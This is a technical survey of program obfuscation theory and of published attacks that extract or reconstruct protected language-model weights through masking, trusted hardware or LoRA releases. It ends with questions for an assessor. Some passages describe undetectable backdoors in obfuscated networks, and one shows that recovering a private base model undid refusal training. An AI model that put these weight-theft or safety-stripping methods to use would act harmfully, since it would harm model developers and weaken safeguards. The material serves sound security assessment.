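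In 2014, Nir Bitansky, Ran Canetti, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen showed that whether extractable one-way functions exist can depend on a limit on the length of the auxiliary input. These functions are hard to invert, but anyone who produces an output must in effect know an input for it, because an efficient procedure can extract one from that person's code and auxiliary input. If iO exists, no such function withstands auxiliary input of every polynomial length. For auxiliary input below a fixed length, they constructed a slightly relaxed version from assumptions such as the subexponential hardness of LWE.

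The idea is again to compare short programs with long strings. The function normally stretches a short seed into a long random-looking string, but it also accepts a program as input and returns what the program prints. An attacker's code and auxiliary input together form a program that prints the attacker's output. If they are short enough, this program is a valid input to the function, and the extractor can simply return it. A random long string almost never has such a short program, which keeps the function hard to invert. An attacker may run for longer than the function can, so the full construction uses short certificates that a long computation gave a certain result.

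This result concerns one-way functions and does not provide an obfuscator for PRFs. A limit on length may also protect obfuscated PRFs less than the 2014 attacks suggest, because witness encryption has improved. *Praxis* (Tse, Vanjani and Vesely, 2026) presents a scheme whose ciphertext is 7.88 GiB for every NP statement and takes seconds to produce on a laptop. The size is constant because the sender encrypts to the verifier of a short proof. The recipient proves that they have a witness, then uses that proof to decrypt.

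This suggests a version of the attack in which z does not grow with the program. The sender could encrypt a bit to the statement "I know a program of at most m bits whose outputs on I have this 256-bit hash". The ciphertext would be about 8.5 gigabytes, smaller than the ten-gigabyte program in the earlier example.

The ordinary guarantee of witness encryption is useless here, because there are vastly more m-bit programs than 256-bit hashes, so some program is almost certain to fit even if the outputs are random. Praxis, however, is extractable, meaning that anyone who can tell which bit it encrypts must in effect have a witness. A simulator that learned the bit would therefore yield either a short program for the outputs, which pseudo-entropy rules out, or a collision, which a good hash function rules out.

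The proof of extraction holds in idealised models of groups and hash functions, under a lattice assumption and with an honest setup of the proof system. In the idealised group model, the extractor is given every group operation the attacker performs. Outside that model, an obfuscated program held by the attacker could hide these operations, which is how Garg and colleagues' conjectured attack on extractable witness encryption works. The shorter z is therefore less certain than the original one.

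Using it would also take a lot of computation, since the attacker would have to prove what a ten-gigabyte program outputs on more than 600 million inputs. For the 10,000-bit code generator, the attacker would have to prove the outputs of only 101 short runs, but the ciphertext is millions of times longer than the program. A limit on length would exclude this ciphertext, even though a customer with a laptop could now make it.

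### Differing-inputs obfuscation and public coins

Differing-inputs obfuscation also requires unpredictability, since its guarantee applies to two programs only if nobody who has the auxiliary input can find an input on which the programs' outputs differ.

Garg and colleagues' signing program, which they used against extractable witness encryption, also applies here. Suppose one program always outputs 0, and the other outputs 1 when it receives a message with a valid signature. Finding an input on which they differ then means finding such a signature. The auxiliary input is again the obfuscated signing program, which runs any program it receives on a freshly signed message and returns one bit. An attacker can give it the obfuscated program and tell from that bit which of the two programs was obfuscated. If the signing program can be obfuscated well enough to hide its signatures, as Garg and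 colleagues conjecture, then the condition holds because the attacker can't find a differing input, but the promise fails because the attacker can still tell the programs apart. As with PRO, the condition does not cover attackers who use the obfuscated code as an input.

Elette Boyle and Rafael Pass showed that limiting the length of the auxiliary input does not solve the problem here. If an indistinguishability obfuscator achieves differing-inputs security for slightly larger programs without auxiliary input, combining it with iO gives the same security with auxiliary input of bounded length. The larger programs can output the auxiliary input when run on a few reserved inputs, and a second layer of obfuscation removes this behavior. Any counterexample that uses bounded auxiliary input can therefore be converted into one that uses none.

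Yuval Ishai, Omkant Pandey and Amit Sahai proposed a different restriction in 2014, called public-coin differing-inputs obfuscation. It applies only when finding a differing input is hard even for someone who sees all the random choices used to generate the two programs and the auxiliary input. This excludes the signing program, because its signing key is one of those choices.

The same restriction would stop the attacks on VBB security for functions with high pseudo-entropy. The coins used for the witness encryption reveal the encrypted bit, those used to create the evaluator reveal its key s, and those used to create Goldwasser and Kalai's second filter function reveal K. In each case the simulator could compute the answer as easily as the attacker. But the restriction also excludes Bob's second mail filter, because Alice's secret key is among the random choices used to create it. Such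 a definition would not protect a company that releases several programs with the same key.

Public coins may not be enough for differing-inputs obfuscation either. Assuming a suitable hash function, Boyle and Pass proved that the public-coin version for Turing machines cannot coexist with one-way functions that remain extractable for a certain efficiently generated auxiliary input. Public coins have some support in the related case of witness encryption. According to Tse and colleagues, Chen and Vaikuntanathan proved in 2026 that one scheme is extractable for statements chosen with public coins, under an assumption called KOALA.

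The restrictions compare as follows:

| Restriction | What the attacker may have | Known construction | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target y stays unpredictable given f and the auxiliary input | Anything that does not help to guess y, including f itself | Compute-and-compare obfuscation from LWE | None for these programs, but the method does not extend to all evasive functions |
| The function's whole table looks random given the auxiliary input (PRO) | Anything without a detectable connection to the table | Only from a form of evasive LWE that is false | Two witness encryptions to h² values, or a function that prints its own ciphertext |
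| As for PRO, but the two keys must give the same function (iPRO) | The same as for PRO | Any iO | None |
| The auxiliary input is shorter than a fixed limit | Any string below the limit | Extractable one-way functions, but no obfuscator for PRFs | For differing-inputs obfuscation, the programs can print the auxiliary input themselves |
| Nobody can find an input on which two programs differ | Anything that does not reveal such an input | None from standard assumptions | An obfuscated signing program, if it hides its signatures |
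| The maker of the auxiliary input publishes all random choices | Nothing made with a secret key | Extractable witness encryption under KOALA | The differing-inputs version for Turing machines conflicts with some extractable one-way functions |

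## Whether the theorem applies to a neural network

Suppose a company publishes a language model as an obfuscated program and claims black-box protection for its weights, the billions of numbers set in training. The theorems concern circuits with a definite output for every input. A computer stores the network's numbers with fixed precision, so a circuit can do the same arithmetic. The output is definite if the program always picks the highest-scoring token (a word or piece of a word).

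Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, show how to obfuscate a neural network, assuming that iO exists. Their procedure rounds each input to k bits, builds a circuit for the network, applies iO, and converts the result back into a network. The new network only approximates the old one. If the old network's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, their error bounds add up to at most 7L/2ᵏ, which is below 0.001 for L = 100 and k = 20. The procedure provides only iO, which is weaker than VBB security, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that iO remains impractical.

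No published paper appears to apply the pseudo-entropy test to a trained network, so the conclusions below about the three kinds of model, and the calculations supporting them, are inferences from the definitions.

### Naming the class and the secret

VBB security is trivial to achieve for a single known function. If the class contains only one network for each input length, the simulator can have that network built in, so even publishing the plain weights meets the definition. The assessor therefore has to state what the company drew at random and from which distribution.

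The most natural choice is the whole set of weights. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) writes W ← Train(D), where D is a fixed dataset withheld from the attacker and Train is a randomised procedure. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so repeating it produces a different network each time. Drawing a circuit from the class then means running the training once. How much is secret depends on what else is public. If the company has published its data, code and random seed, anyone with enough hardware can in principle repeat the run, and the class has one member.

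If the company fine-tuned a public model, the secret is only the change that fine-tuning made. An observer can run the public model, so only outputs that fine-tuning altered can contribute entropy. The secret might instead be a cryptographic key that the company placed inside the network, in which case the weights could be public.

The theorems are also asymptotic, whereas a released model has a fixed size. Yang and colleagues observe that the security parameter of a weight-release scheme is often fixed and implicit, for example in the size of the model. For an actual release, one can only compare the length of the obfuscated program with the apparent entropy of its outputs.

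### A model that queries give away

Some models are easy to reconstruct from their answers. Suppose the company's fine-tuning adds a small module that multiplies a list of 4,096 internal numbers by a secret matrix, and the company obfuscates only this module. A user who enters a list with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else gets back one column of the matrix. After 4,096 such queries, one for each place, the user has the whole matrix, apart from rounding. An obfuscator for this module can therefore meet the VBB definition perfectly without protecting anything, as with the learnable functions in *On obfuscating point functions*.

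Larger networks are harder to reverse-engineer. *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025) belongs to a line of research on recovering weights from queries. That research includes attacks that their inventors describe as polynomial-time, some of which use only the network's final label. A later paper questions whether the label-only attack runs in polynomial time.

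If an efficient method could recover the exact function of certain networks from queries, those networks would fail the pseudo-entropy test. An approximate reconstruction would not be enough to show this, because the replaced values might differ from the true ones only where the reconstruction is unreliable.

### A model with a cryptographic function inside

Suppose the company adds a feature to its model. When a prompt begins with "tag:", the program applies a PRF with a secret key to the rest of the prompt and prints the 128-bit result. The set I can then consist of "tag: 1", "tag: 2" and so on, and the class passes the test no matter how predictable the model's ordinary answers are.

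In the attack with dependent auxiliary input, the encrypted bit can be any property of the hidden circuit that queries do not reveal. The hidden circuit is now the whole program, so the attack can expose more than the tags, such as one bit of one weight. If the obfuscated program is 128 billion bits long, a list of one billion and one tags is enough to build the lock, because the list is 128 bits longer than the program.

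Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues show in *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026) that an ordinary network can contain such a function. They work with ReLU networks, which alternate linear steps with a rule that sets negative numbers to zero. Their method builds any cryptographic function into a ReLU network, with a proof of security, and adds only a constant number of layers and a linear number of neurons. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), others had already compiled cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

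Whether the theorem applies to a network depends on how the cipher is built into it. A cipher is defined on bits, but a network also accepts other real numbers, such as 0.37. Gerault and colleagues found that the natural way to build a block cipher as a network is insecure against such inputs. Their attack runs in linear time and succeeded every time against full AES-128, a standard cipher. Someone who can send arbitrary real numbers to such a network can break the cipher with queries alone, so its outputs would no longer provide pseudo-entropy. With the protected construction, the secret stays hidden under these queries and the theorem applies.

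If witness encryption exists, no company can guarantee VBB security with auxiliary input for every network of a general type, because some of those networks compute PRFs.

A cryptographic component does not always have this effect. If a network uses a key only to check whether a user is authorised, it rejects almost every input, and its rejections have no more entropy than those of a password checker. Similarly, the network backdoored by Kalavasis and colleagues behaves normally unless the lowest-order digits of the input contain a secret seed and a valid signature on the rest of the input. A fixed list of inputs will almost certainly contain no such trigger, so the backdoor adds nothing to the pseudo-entropy of the outputs.

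A chatbot can pass the test without any added feature if it chooses its words at random. The obfuscated program gets its random bits by applying a secret pseudorandom function to the prompt. Let I consist of prompts such as "Write story number 1", for which no complete answer has a probability above one half. Goldwasser and Kalai's argument for randomised signatures also works here. If each story is replaced with a new one, written by the same model with truly random bits, no efficient observer can notice the change, and each new story contributes at least one bit of entropy. The argument does not apply if users supply the random bits themselves or see the model's scores for each token, as they do when a company releases ordinary weights.

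Obfuscation can also keep a buyer from detecting a backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if iO and one-way functions exist, nobody can tell an honestly obfuscated network from one with their backdoor, even with access to all the weights. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender who only has to decide whether a given input triggers a backdoor. They prove that an efficient defence exists for every efficiently learnable class, but that none exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if iO and puncturable PRFs exist. The attacker in their game chooses the original function, so the negative result concerns the hardest circuits and doesn't settle whether an efficient defence exists for networks produced by ordinary training.

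### An ordinary trained model

Nobody has proved whether a language model has high pseudo-entropy if it contains no key and always picks the highest-scoring token.

The requirement is hard to meet because the outputs must have more apparent entropy than an obfuscated program could store. That program is normally at least as long as the weights, which are the only secret and therefore limit the outputs' true entropy. The outputs must therefore still look unpredictable after an observer has seen enough of them to determine the weights in principle. PRFs are designed to have this property, but language models are not trained to have it, so a trained model would have it only by accident.

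Randomness in training is the main reason to think it might happen. Two runs on the same data, with different initial weights and a different order of examples, produce different networks. Where two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference between the networks determines which one each network outputs. The test also requires only one suitable set I, and the inputs in it need not be sensible. Long strings of random characters are good candidates for these inputs, because the training data provides little guidance on how to continue them and each network may continue them differently.

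Networks with different weights can still produce the same outputs. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, does not change what the network computes. A long answer also adds less entropy than it seems to. Two models' texts diverge once they choose different words, but an observer who has read one text up to a given word may find the next word easy to predict. Each token adds only the uncertainty that remains given everything else the observer knows.

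Public information makes high pseudo-entropy less likely. Models trained on much the same public text learn many of the same facts and phrases, so a similar model may predict most of the hidden model's tokens. Many answers are also easy to check. If a prompt asks for 17 times 23, the observer knows the output should be 391 and would notice a random replacement.

Neighbouring inputs are an even greater problem for image classifiers. The observer may query everything outside I, so they can check the label of a photograph in I by querying thousands of copies with invisible changes to the pixels. Almost all of these copies will get the same label as the original, and there are far too many for I to contain them all. The replacement label must therefore almost always be the true one, and it contributes almost no entropy. If the network outputs precise scores instead of a label, the same method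 reveals all but the last digits. If each input number has k bits, changing its last bit moves the score by at most L/2ᵏ, where L is the constant from above, so only digits smaller than that can remain unpredictable.

Ordinary image classifiers therefore probably fail the test. It is less clear whether language models do, because changing one character can change the meaning of a prompt or change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. But a language model's outputs on similar prompts still help predict its output on the original prompt, unlike a PRF's outputs on neighbouring inputs.

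### How many outputs it would take

A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. In the best case for the attack, the obfuscated program is no longer than this. If the model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a token drawn uniformly from it has about 17 bits of entropy, so the model would have to produce at least 7.5 billion completely unpredictable tokens in response to the fixed prompts.

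Real tokens are more predictable. If a related model narrows each one down to two equally likely candidates, each token has only 1 bit of uncertainty left, and the prompts must produce 128 billion tokens. The rest of the calculation is in the table.

| Uncertainty left in each token | Tokens needed to exceed 128 billion bits |
|---|---|
| 17 bits | 7.5 billion |
| 1 bit | 128 billion |
| 0.1 bit | 1.28 trillion |
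| 0.01 bit | 12.8 trillion |

At one dollar per million tokens, for example, a customer could buy the list in the first row for $7,500 and the one in the last row for $12.8 million. An obfuscator that makes the program 1,000 times longer multiplies every figure by 1,000. The margin of n bits that Bitansky and colleagues use is negligible at this scale.

Far fewer prompts are needed if the program prints its scores for all 128,000 tokens. At 16 bits each, those scores take up about 2 million bits, but they are not independent. The last layer typically computes them from a few thousand internal numbers, and an observer who had worked out that layer could check new scores against it. With 4,096 internal numbers of 16 bits, each position in a text can contribute at most 65,536 bits, so the prompts would need about 2 million positions if those numbers were wholly unpredictable, and about 31 million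 if only the last bit of each were. A model could therefore pass the test because of trailing digits that don't matter to users.

### Exact copies and approximate copies

The last example shows why the definition of a copy matters. In the attacks, a program opens the lock only if it reproduces every output on I exactly. But a competitor usually wants a model that answers about as well, and can get one by distillation, training a new model (the student) on the old model's answers.

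Distillation needs only query access, which the simulator also has, so even perfect VBB security would not prevent distillation. Yang and colleagues face the same problem when they define what it means for a release to prevent efficient use. Any polynomial-time attacker could distil the released program into a faster one, so their definition limits the attacker to less computation than a single run of the released program takes.

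A student model can also block the attack. Suppose someone with only query access trains a student with 1 billion 16-bit weights that matches the hidden model on 99% of the tokens. They can turn it into an exact program by adding a list of corrections. The list takes about 0.25 bits per token on average, with 0.08 to record which tokens are wrong and 0.17 to record the right ones. The student takes up 16 billion of the 128 billion bits, and the remaining 112 billion are enough for corrections covering about 450 billion tokens. If I contains fewer tokens than that, the corrected student is short enough to open the lock, and the simulator learns the bit just as the attacker does. If the student matches the model on only 90% of the tokens, the limit falls to about 52 billion tokens.

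One could change the lock to open for any short program that matches 99% of the tokens. If the tokens are wholly unpredictable, this raises the number of tokens required only from 7.5 billion to about 7.7 billion. But the student above would then open the lock without any corrections. The attack works only if the lock requires more accuracy than anyone can reach with queries, related models and public data. Evidence that students imitate a model closely is therefore evidence that this attack would fail, and also a reason to expect little from black-box protection.

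### What a positive verdict would mean

If a class of models did pass the test, no obfuscator could give it a general black-box guarantee. Assuming witness encryption, the guarantee would fail with auxiliary input that depends on the hidden model. Assuming the required iO, it would fail even with a string prepared before the company trained the model. A vendor could not truthfully promise that the obfuscated program reveals nothing beyond what users could learn from queries and any other information they have.

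Even if the theorem applied to a neural network, that would not mean anyone could read off the weights. With dependent auxiliary input, the leaked bit is either a random bit unrelated to the model or something the maker of the auxiliary input already knew. With independent auxiliary input, the bit depends on the model only through its answers on I, which anyone with query access can collect. The model might still have ordinary VBB security, which would protect its weights from attackers whose other information is unrelated to the weights.

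Failing the test would not make a release safe either. TaylorMLP, a scheme from 2024, has been a target of a much simpler attack, which uses only the released program. The scheme aims to let users run a language model slowly without seeing its original weights. In place of a weight W, it publishes the products

Θₙ = W · Act⁽ⁿ⁾(x) / n!

for several values of n. Here Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th derivative of a public function, and x is a hidden number. Yang and colleagues divide one product by another, which cancels W and leaves an equation for x alone.

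For example, let Act(x) = x³, W = 5 and x = 2. The first two derivatives are 3x² and 6x, which both equal 12 at x = 2, so the scheme publishes Θ₁ = 60 and Θ₂ = 30. An attacker computes 2Θ₂/Θ₁ = 1, which must equal 6x/(3x²), or 2/x, so x is 2 and W is 60/12 = 5.

On six models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, the attack recovered at least 99.76% of the protected weights to within 1%. Attacking the largest model took under ten minutes on a computer without a graphics processor and cost an estimated 22 cents.

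### What weight-release schemes promise instead

Yang and colleagues propose three definitions of security for released weights, none of which is VBB. An attacker breaks the first by recovering the weights to within a tolerance, and the second by producing the model's answers with less computation than the released program needs. In the third, the attacker receives two sets of weights from separate training runs on the same data and a release made from one of them, and must identify which set was used.

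The third definition is too strong. If the two models answer some prompt differently, the attacker can run the release on that prompt and see which model it matches. No scheme that preserves the model's answers can therefore meet the definition, unless the limit on the attacker's computation is too low to run this test. iO avoids the problem by requiring indistinguishability only between programs that compute the same function.

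*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) evaluates an attack by the surrogate model it produces, so it concerns approximate copying. It proves that applying one method of disguising weights on top of another is at least as hard to attack as either method alone, provided that an attacker who sees only one method at work could efficiently simulate everything the combination would reveal.

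*Amulet* (2025) makes a claim much closer to VBB security. It describes a system that runs a disguised model on the user's device with the help of a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the device's owner cannot inspect. The paper states that the disguised weights have zero mutual information with the original ones, and that the system as a whole reveals no more than a "completely black-box, label-only model".

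No self-contained program could meet this claim, because anyone who can run a program on every input learns something about its weights. The claim is possible only because *Amulet*'s users do not have a complete working program without the trusted hardware. The attacks of 2005 and 2014 do not apply, because they require the attacker to feed such a program into the auxiliary input.

The protection in *Amulet* depends on the hardware and the proof. *Amulet* infers secrecy for the whole model from perfect secrecy in each layer. An assessor should check that step with particular care, including whether it holds for many queries as well as one. In the master-password example, each obfuscated checker was secure by itself, but 148 of them together revealed the password.

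## What related models and training data reveal about protected weights

A company that builds a language model often fine-tunes a public one because training from scratch costs too much. An attacker can then download the public model, which is closely related to the protected one. VBB security with auxiliary input limits only what the obfuscated program reveals beyond what could be learned from the public model and queries to the protected one, because the simulator receives the public model too. The company, however, cares about everything the attacker learns, including what the public model helps reveal.

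An attack can break VBB security without harming the company, as when the customer recovers their own coin toss. A competitor who distils the model does harm the company, even though VBB security still holds.

Most of the experiments below test attacks on schemes that hide part of a network in trusted hardware or disguise its weights with lightweight arithmetic. The schemes' failures show how much attackers gain from information they are likely to have. These failures are not instances of the 2005 and 2014 theorems, because none of the schemes is a VBB obfuscator.

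### Relative and total leakage

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares attackers who try to copy a fine-tuned model. All of them have the public base model and a few labelled examples obtained by querying the fine-tuned model, fewer than 1% of the number used to train it. Some also have the fine-tuned model's weights, either masked or plain. The table gives the accuracy of the copies, with one masking scheme as the example.

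| Model and task | Base and queries only | Masked weights as well | Plain weights as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, recognising duplicate questions | 75.4% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| BERT, telling positive reviews from negative | 55.3% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| GPT2-XL, telling positive reviews from negative | 67.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| ViT, sorting images into 100 classes | 44.1% | 89.9% | 92.8% |

An attacker with only the base and queries is in the simulator's position. For duplicate questions, the attacker could reach 75.4% without the masked weights and reaches 90.7% with them. The difference, about 15 percentage points, is the relative leakage. Perfect protection would hold the attacker to 75.4%, but no lower.

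This comparison is only a rough substitute for the VBB definition. A simulator may make any polynomial number of queries and use the best possible method, while these attackers have few examples and one way of training. A better query-based attack would narrow the gap. Neither a large gap nor the absence of one therefore proves whether VBB security holds.

Researchers usually divide an attacker's accuracy by the black-box baseline, which is the accuracy of an attacker without the protected weights. This ratio depends heavily on the task. Guessing between two equally common answers is right half the time, so the ratio can hardly exceed 2, but with 100 such answers it could in principle approach 100. Ratios are comparable only when they come from the same models and tasks.

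### Hiding part of a network

Running a whole network in trusted hardware can make it about 50 times slower. Many designs therefore keep only part of the network there and run the rest on the device's graphics processor, where the user can read the weights.

In *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), Zhang, Gong and colleagues sorted ten such designs into five types and attacked one design of each type. The attacker had a public pre-trained model with the same or an equivalent architecture, and could query the protected model for a small number of labels. In tests on three image networks and four datasets, the attacker's copies were on average 3.76 to 4.28 times as accurate as the baseline, depending on the design. Without any protection, they were also 4.28 times as accurate.

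An attacker can use the public model as a substitute for whatever the hardware hides. One design hid the last layer, and another hid the largest 1% of the weights. The papers that introduced these designs reported that both resisted attack, but the attackers in those papers did not start from a pre-trained model or public data.

Hiding more of the network helps, but the amount of computation in trusted hardware soon becomes impractical. For the four designs with an adjustable hidden part, reducing model theft to the baseline required keeping an average of 82% to 95% of the computation there. The amount needed was also hard to predict. When the hidden part was the deepest layers of one network, AlexNet, 39% of the computation was enough for two datasets, but the other two required all of it.

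### Matching masked weights to a public base

Another approach sends the large matrix multiplications to the graphics processor but masks the weights first. A typical scheme multiplies each column of a weight matrix by a secret number and shuffles the columns. The trusted hardware can undo both changes in the result with little computation.

If we think of each column as an arrow, multiplying it changes its length and shuffling changes its place in the list, but neither changes its direction. Fine-tuning hardly changes the direction either. Suppose a public model has the columns (3, 4) and (4, −3), and fine-tuning turns them into (3.1, 4) and (4, −2.9). The company multiplies them by 10 and 2, swaps them, and releases (8, −5.8) and (31, 40). These still point in almost the same directions as (4, −3) and (3, 4), respectively.

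Wang and colleagues used this similarity against five masking schemes on BERT, GPT-2, GPT2-XL and the image model ViT. They found the correct position of at least 99.98% of the columns in the models where they measured this. Their copies averaged 1.67 times the baseline accuracy, compared with 1.70 for unprotected weights. One scheme trains the model to differ from its public base, but this reduced the ratio only to 1.64, because a model that moves too far from its base loses accuracy.

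Earlier evaluations often had the attacker train directly from the masked weights, as if they were ordinary weights. When Wang and colleagues repeated this test, the copies averaged about 0.64 times the baseline, so this attacker would have done better without the masked weights. The same masked weights can therefore appear safer than full protection or almost unprotected, depending on whether the attacker compares them with the base model.

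### A repair that lasted a year

To hide the directions, Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column. Against ArrowCloak, their own attack reached only 1.10 times the baseline. They also argued that recovering the weights amounts to solving an LWE problem and would therefore be intractable.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, found that this argument runs in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues rewrote the recovery problem to look like LWE, but showing that recovery is hard requires turning LWE problems into recovery problems, so that anyone who could recover weights could also solve LWE. Rewriting the recovery problem does not make it hard, just as "is this number even?" stays easy when written as a complicated logical formula. The matrices in the rewritten problem also lack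 the independent random entries that LWE requires.

A flawed proof does not mean a scheme is insecure, but Liu and colleagues also broke ArrowCloak. All the masks in a layer are multiples of the same arrow, so they leave a pattern across the columns that an attacker can estimate and remove. The columns then match the public base model again. The attack needed only the base model and the masked weights, with no queries or training data.

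On six combinations of model and task, the attack restored 99.92% to 100% of the columns to their original positions. The three recovered text and image classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs. For BERT, the attack took under 12 seconds.

ArrowCloak could use more secret arrows, but the trusted hardware has to correct for each of them. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT with the review task:

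| Secret arrows | Recovered model agrees with the original | Correction work, as a share of running all the protected multiplications in trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

With two possible answers, 48% agreement is about chance, so 512 arrows protect the model. But the correction then takes as much arithmetic as the multiplications the scheme was supposed to move out of the trusted hardware.

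The attack requires the public model from which the protected model was fine-tuned. When Liu and colleagues replaced the true base of a fine-tuned GPT-2 with a separately pre-trained GPT-2 of the same architecture, they matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the recovered model's accuracy fell from 91% to 52%. An attacker can identify the true base from a set of candidates because it gives much clearer matches than the others.

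### Several releases of the same model

Many schemes replace their masks regularly so that an attacker cannot gather observations under a single mask. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* shows that this can make the attack easier, because the weights stay the same while the masks change, and comparing the masked copies helps the attacker separate the two.

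The attack combines the public base, several masked copies and a little labelled data. Across BERT, ViT and two Qwen2.5 language models, the attacker's copies averaged about 1.45 times the baseline, compared with 1.46 for unprotected weights.

One of the broken schemes was LoRO, which changes every weight using a mask that takes few numbers to describe. Xiong, Sun and colleagues designed it after finding a statistical weakness in earlier schemes. *LoRO* reported in 2025 that attackers reached only 0.94 times the baseline against it, compared with at least 3.37 times against other leading methods. In the 2026 attack on BERT with the review task, the copy made from LoRO's masked weights was 93.2% accurate, the same as with plain weights and well above the 58.2% baseline.

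As with the copies of the master-password checker, the simulator would also receive the earlier releases. The relative leakage from the newest release could therefore be zero even though the company had lost its model.

Several releases can also expose a model that the company never published. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) consider a company that keeps its base model private and releases several versions fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA adds to each weight matrix a second matrix that takes far fewer numbers to describe. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, but a LoRA change of rank 16 takes only 131,072 numbers. Each further release therefore gives the attacker about 16.8 million more known values and adds only 131,072 unknowns.

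Horwitz and colleagues recovered the base weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the language model Mistral-7B with very small errors. For ViT, five fine-tuned versions were enough to recover the model's behaviour almost perfectly. The method needs no training data and never runs the models. It took under five minutes for Mistral-7B on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

Recovering a base model from its fine-tuned versions matters for safety as well as trade secrets, because developers often fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests. In the Mistral experiment, recovering the base undid that kind of training. Attackers may also be able to recover a base that a company has kept private. If the company released several LoRA versions with plain weights and a later one with masked weights, an attacker might recover the base from the plain versions and then use it to match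 the masked columns.

### Training data

Attackers may also try to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data, which is called a membership inference attack. This can matter a great deal if the examples are medical records or private photographs. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker other examples from the same dataset, so the attacker could learn how a model's confidence differs between examples it was and wasn't trained on.

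Half of the test examples came from the training data, so random guessing was right 50% of the time, and the attacker without the exposed weights did no better. With the exposed weights, accuracy averaged 1.16 to 1.39 times this baseline, depending on the design. For a ResNet18 network that sorts images into 100 classes, the attacker was right 82.8% of the time with no protection and 81.1% when the hardware hid the last layer.

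Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, studied what an attacker can learn from having a model's unprotected weights from both before and after fine-tuning. Their method searches a large public collection of text for the documents that best account for the change in the weights. These documents can be used to train a similar model, though the method doesn't recover the original training data.

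A model that sorts news articles by topic reached 65% accuracy when trained on randomly chosen public text and 80% when trained on the selected text, which closed about two thirds of the gap to the original model's 88%. For a Llama model fine-tuned on web documents, the selected text reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the original.

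Someone who uses a public base model to recover masked fine-tuned weights then has both sets of weights, which are the starting point for the attack by Morris and colleagues. Errors in the recovered weights might make that attack's search less accurate.

### What removed the advantage

A shared base helped attackers most. Sharing only an architecture was almost useless in the GPT-2 test. Several copies of one model helped against masks that might have stayed secret if attackers had only one copy, and data from the same source helped them identify training examples.

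The defence with the clearest rationale avoids exposing any weights that depend on private data. Zhang and colleagues' TEESlice leaves a public model unchanged on the graphics processor and trains small additional parts that stay in the trusted hardware. The attacker can read the public model, but they could have downloaded it anyway. The stolen copies averaged 1.23 times the baseline, and membership inference was no better than guessing. When the attacker had up to 30,000 labelled examples, there was no statistically significant difference from hiding the whole model. An attacker can learn more in total from more examples, but here the extra examples did not make the exposed weights more useful.

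TEESlice kept about 5% of the computation in trusted hardware. In tests on a desktop computer, it ran 6 to 47 times faster than a fully hidden model, but more slowly than an unprotected one. The average relative loss of accuracy was 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, where accuracy improved. The company has to train the model this way from the start because ordinary fine-tuning spreads private information through all the weights.

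The same separation is harder to achieve for large language models. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that keeping every privately trained LoRA module in trusted hardware causes excessive communication delays. It therefore hides only the modules that would help a thief most, so an assessor again has to check what the exposed modules reveal. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) describes the same difficulty for masking, where schemes with security guarantees are slow and the fast ones are insecure.

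*Understanding the Security Boundary* also proposes a new mask that mixes the rows and columns of each matrix with one another. It takes about as long to run as ArrowCloak. The attack that broke the earlier schemes averaged 1.00 times the baseline against the new mask, with results ranging from 0.78 to 1.31. An attacker can ignore the released weights whenever they make the copy worse, and counting those cases as 1 raises the average to about 1.06. More importantly, the test used the old attack without adapting it to the new mask. ArrowCloak also did well against the attack it was designed to stop, but a different attack broke it a year later.

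A company could also train its model from scratch, so that no public base exists. Wang and colleagues say in *Game of Arrows* that simple masks may be viable in that case, but they did not test it. The attack on TaylorMLP needed only the release, so a scheme can be broken even when the model has no public relative.

### Questions for an assessor

Suppose a vendor claims that its released model reveals no more than a black-box service would. An assessor can ask:

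1. **Which public models share a base with this one?** A similar architecture matters much less than a common set of starting weights. If the vendor says the base is secret, the assessor should ask whether it has released other models made from that base.
2. **What else has the vendor released, or will it release, from the same weights?** This includes earlier versions, LoRA variants and copies with new masks. A test on a single release says little about a product that receives a new mask every week.
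3. **Did the evaluation give the attacker all of this?** The attacker should have the public base, every earlier release and some data of the kind used in training. They should also know how the scheme works and have had time to design an attack for it.
4. **How well does the same attacker do without the protected weights?** The vendor should report this accuracy next to the accuracy with the protected weights, and both as plain percentages. Their difference measures what the release adds. If the first figure is already close to the original model's accuracy, better protection of the weights will not prevent copying.
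5. **Could the baseline be too weak?** An attacker with a tiny query budget makes the gap look larger than it would be for a customer who can query the model for months. The assessor should ask for results with several budgets, up to what a determined customer could afford.
6. **What does the security proof start from?** A valid reduction turns a successful attack on the scheme into a solution of a problem that experts believe is hard. The assessor should check that the proof covers the actual weights and masks, and an attacker who has the related models.
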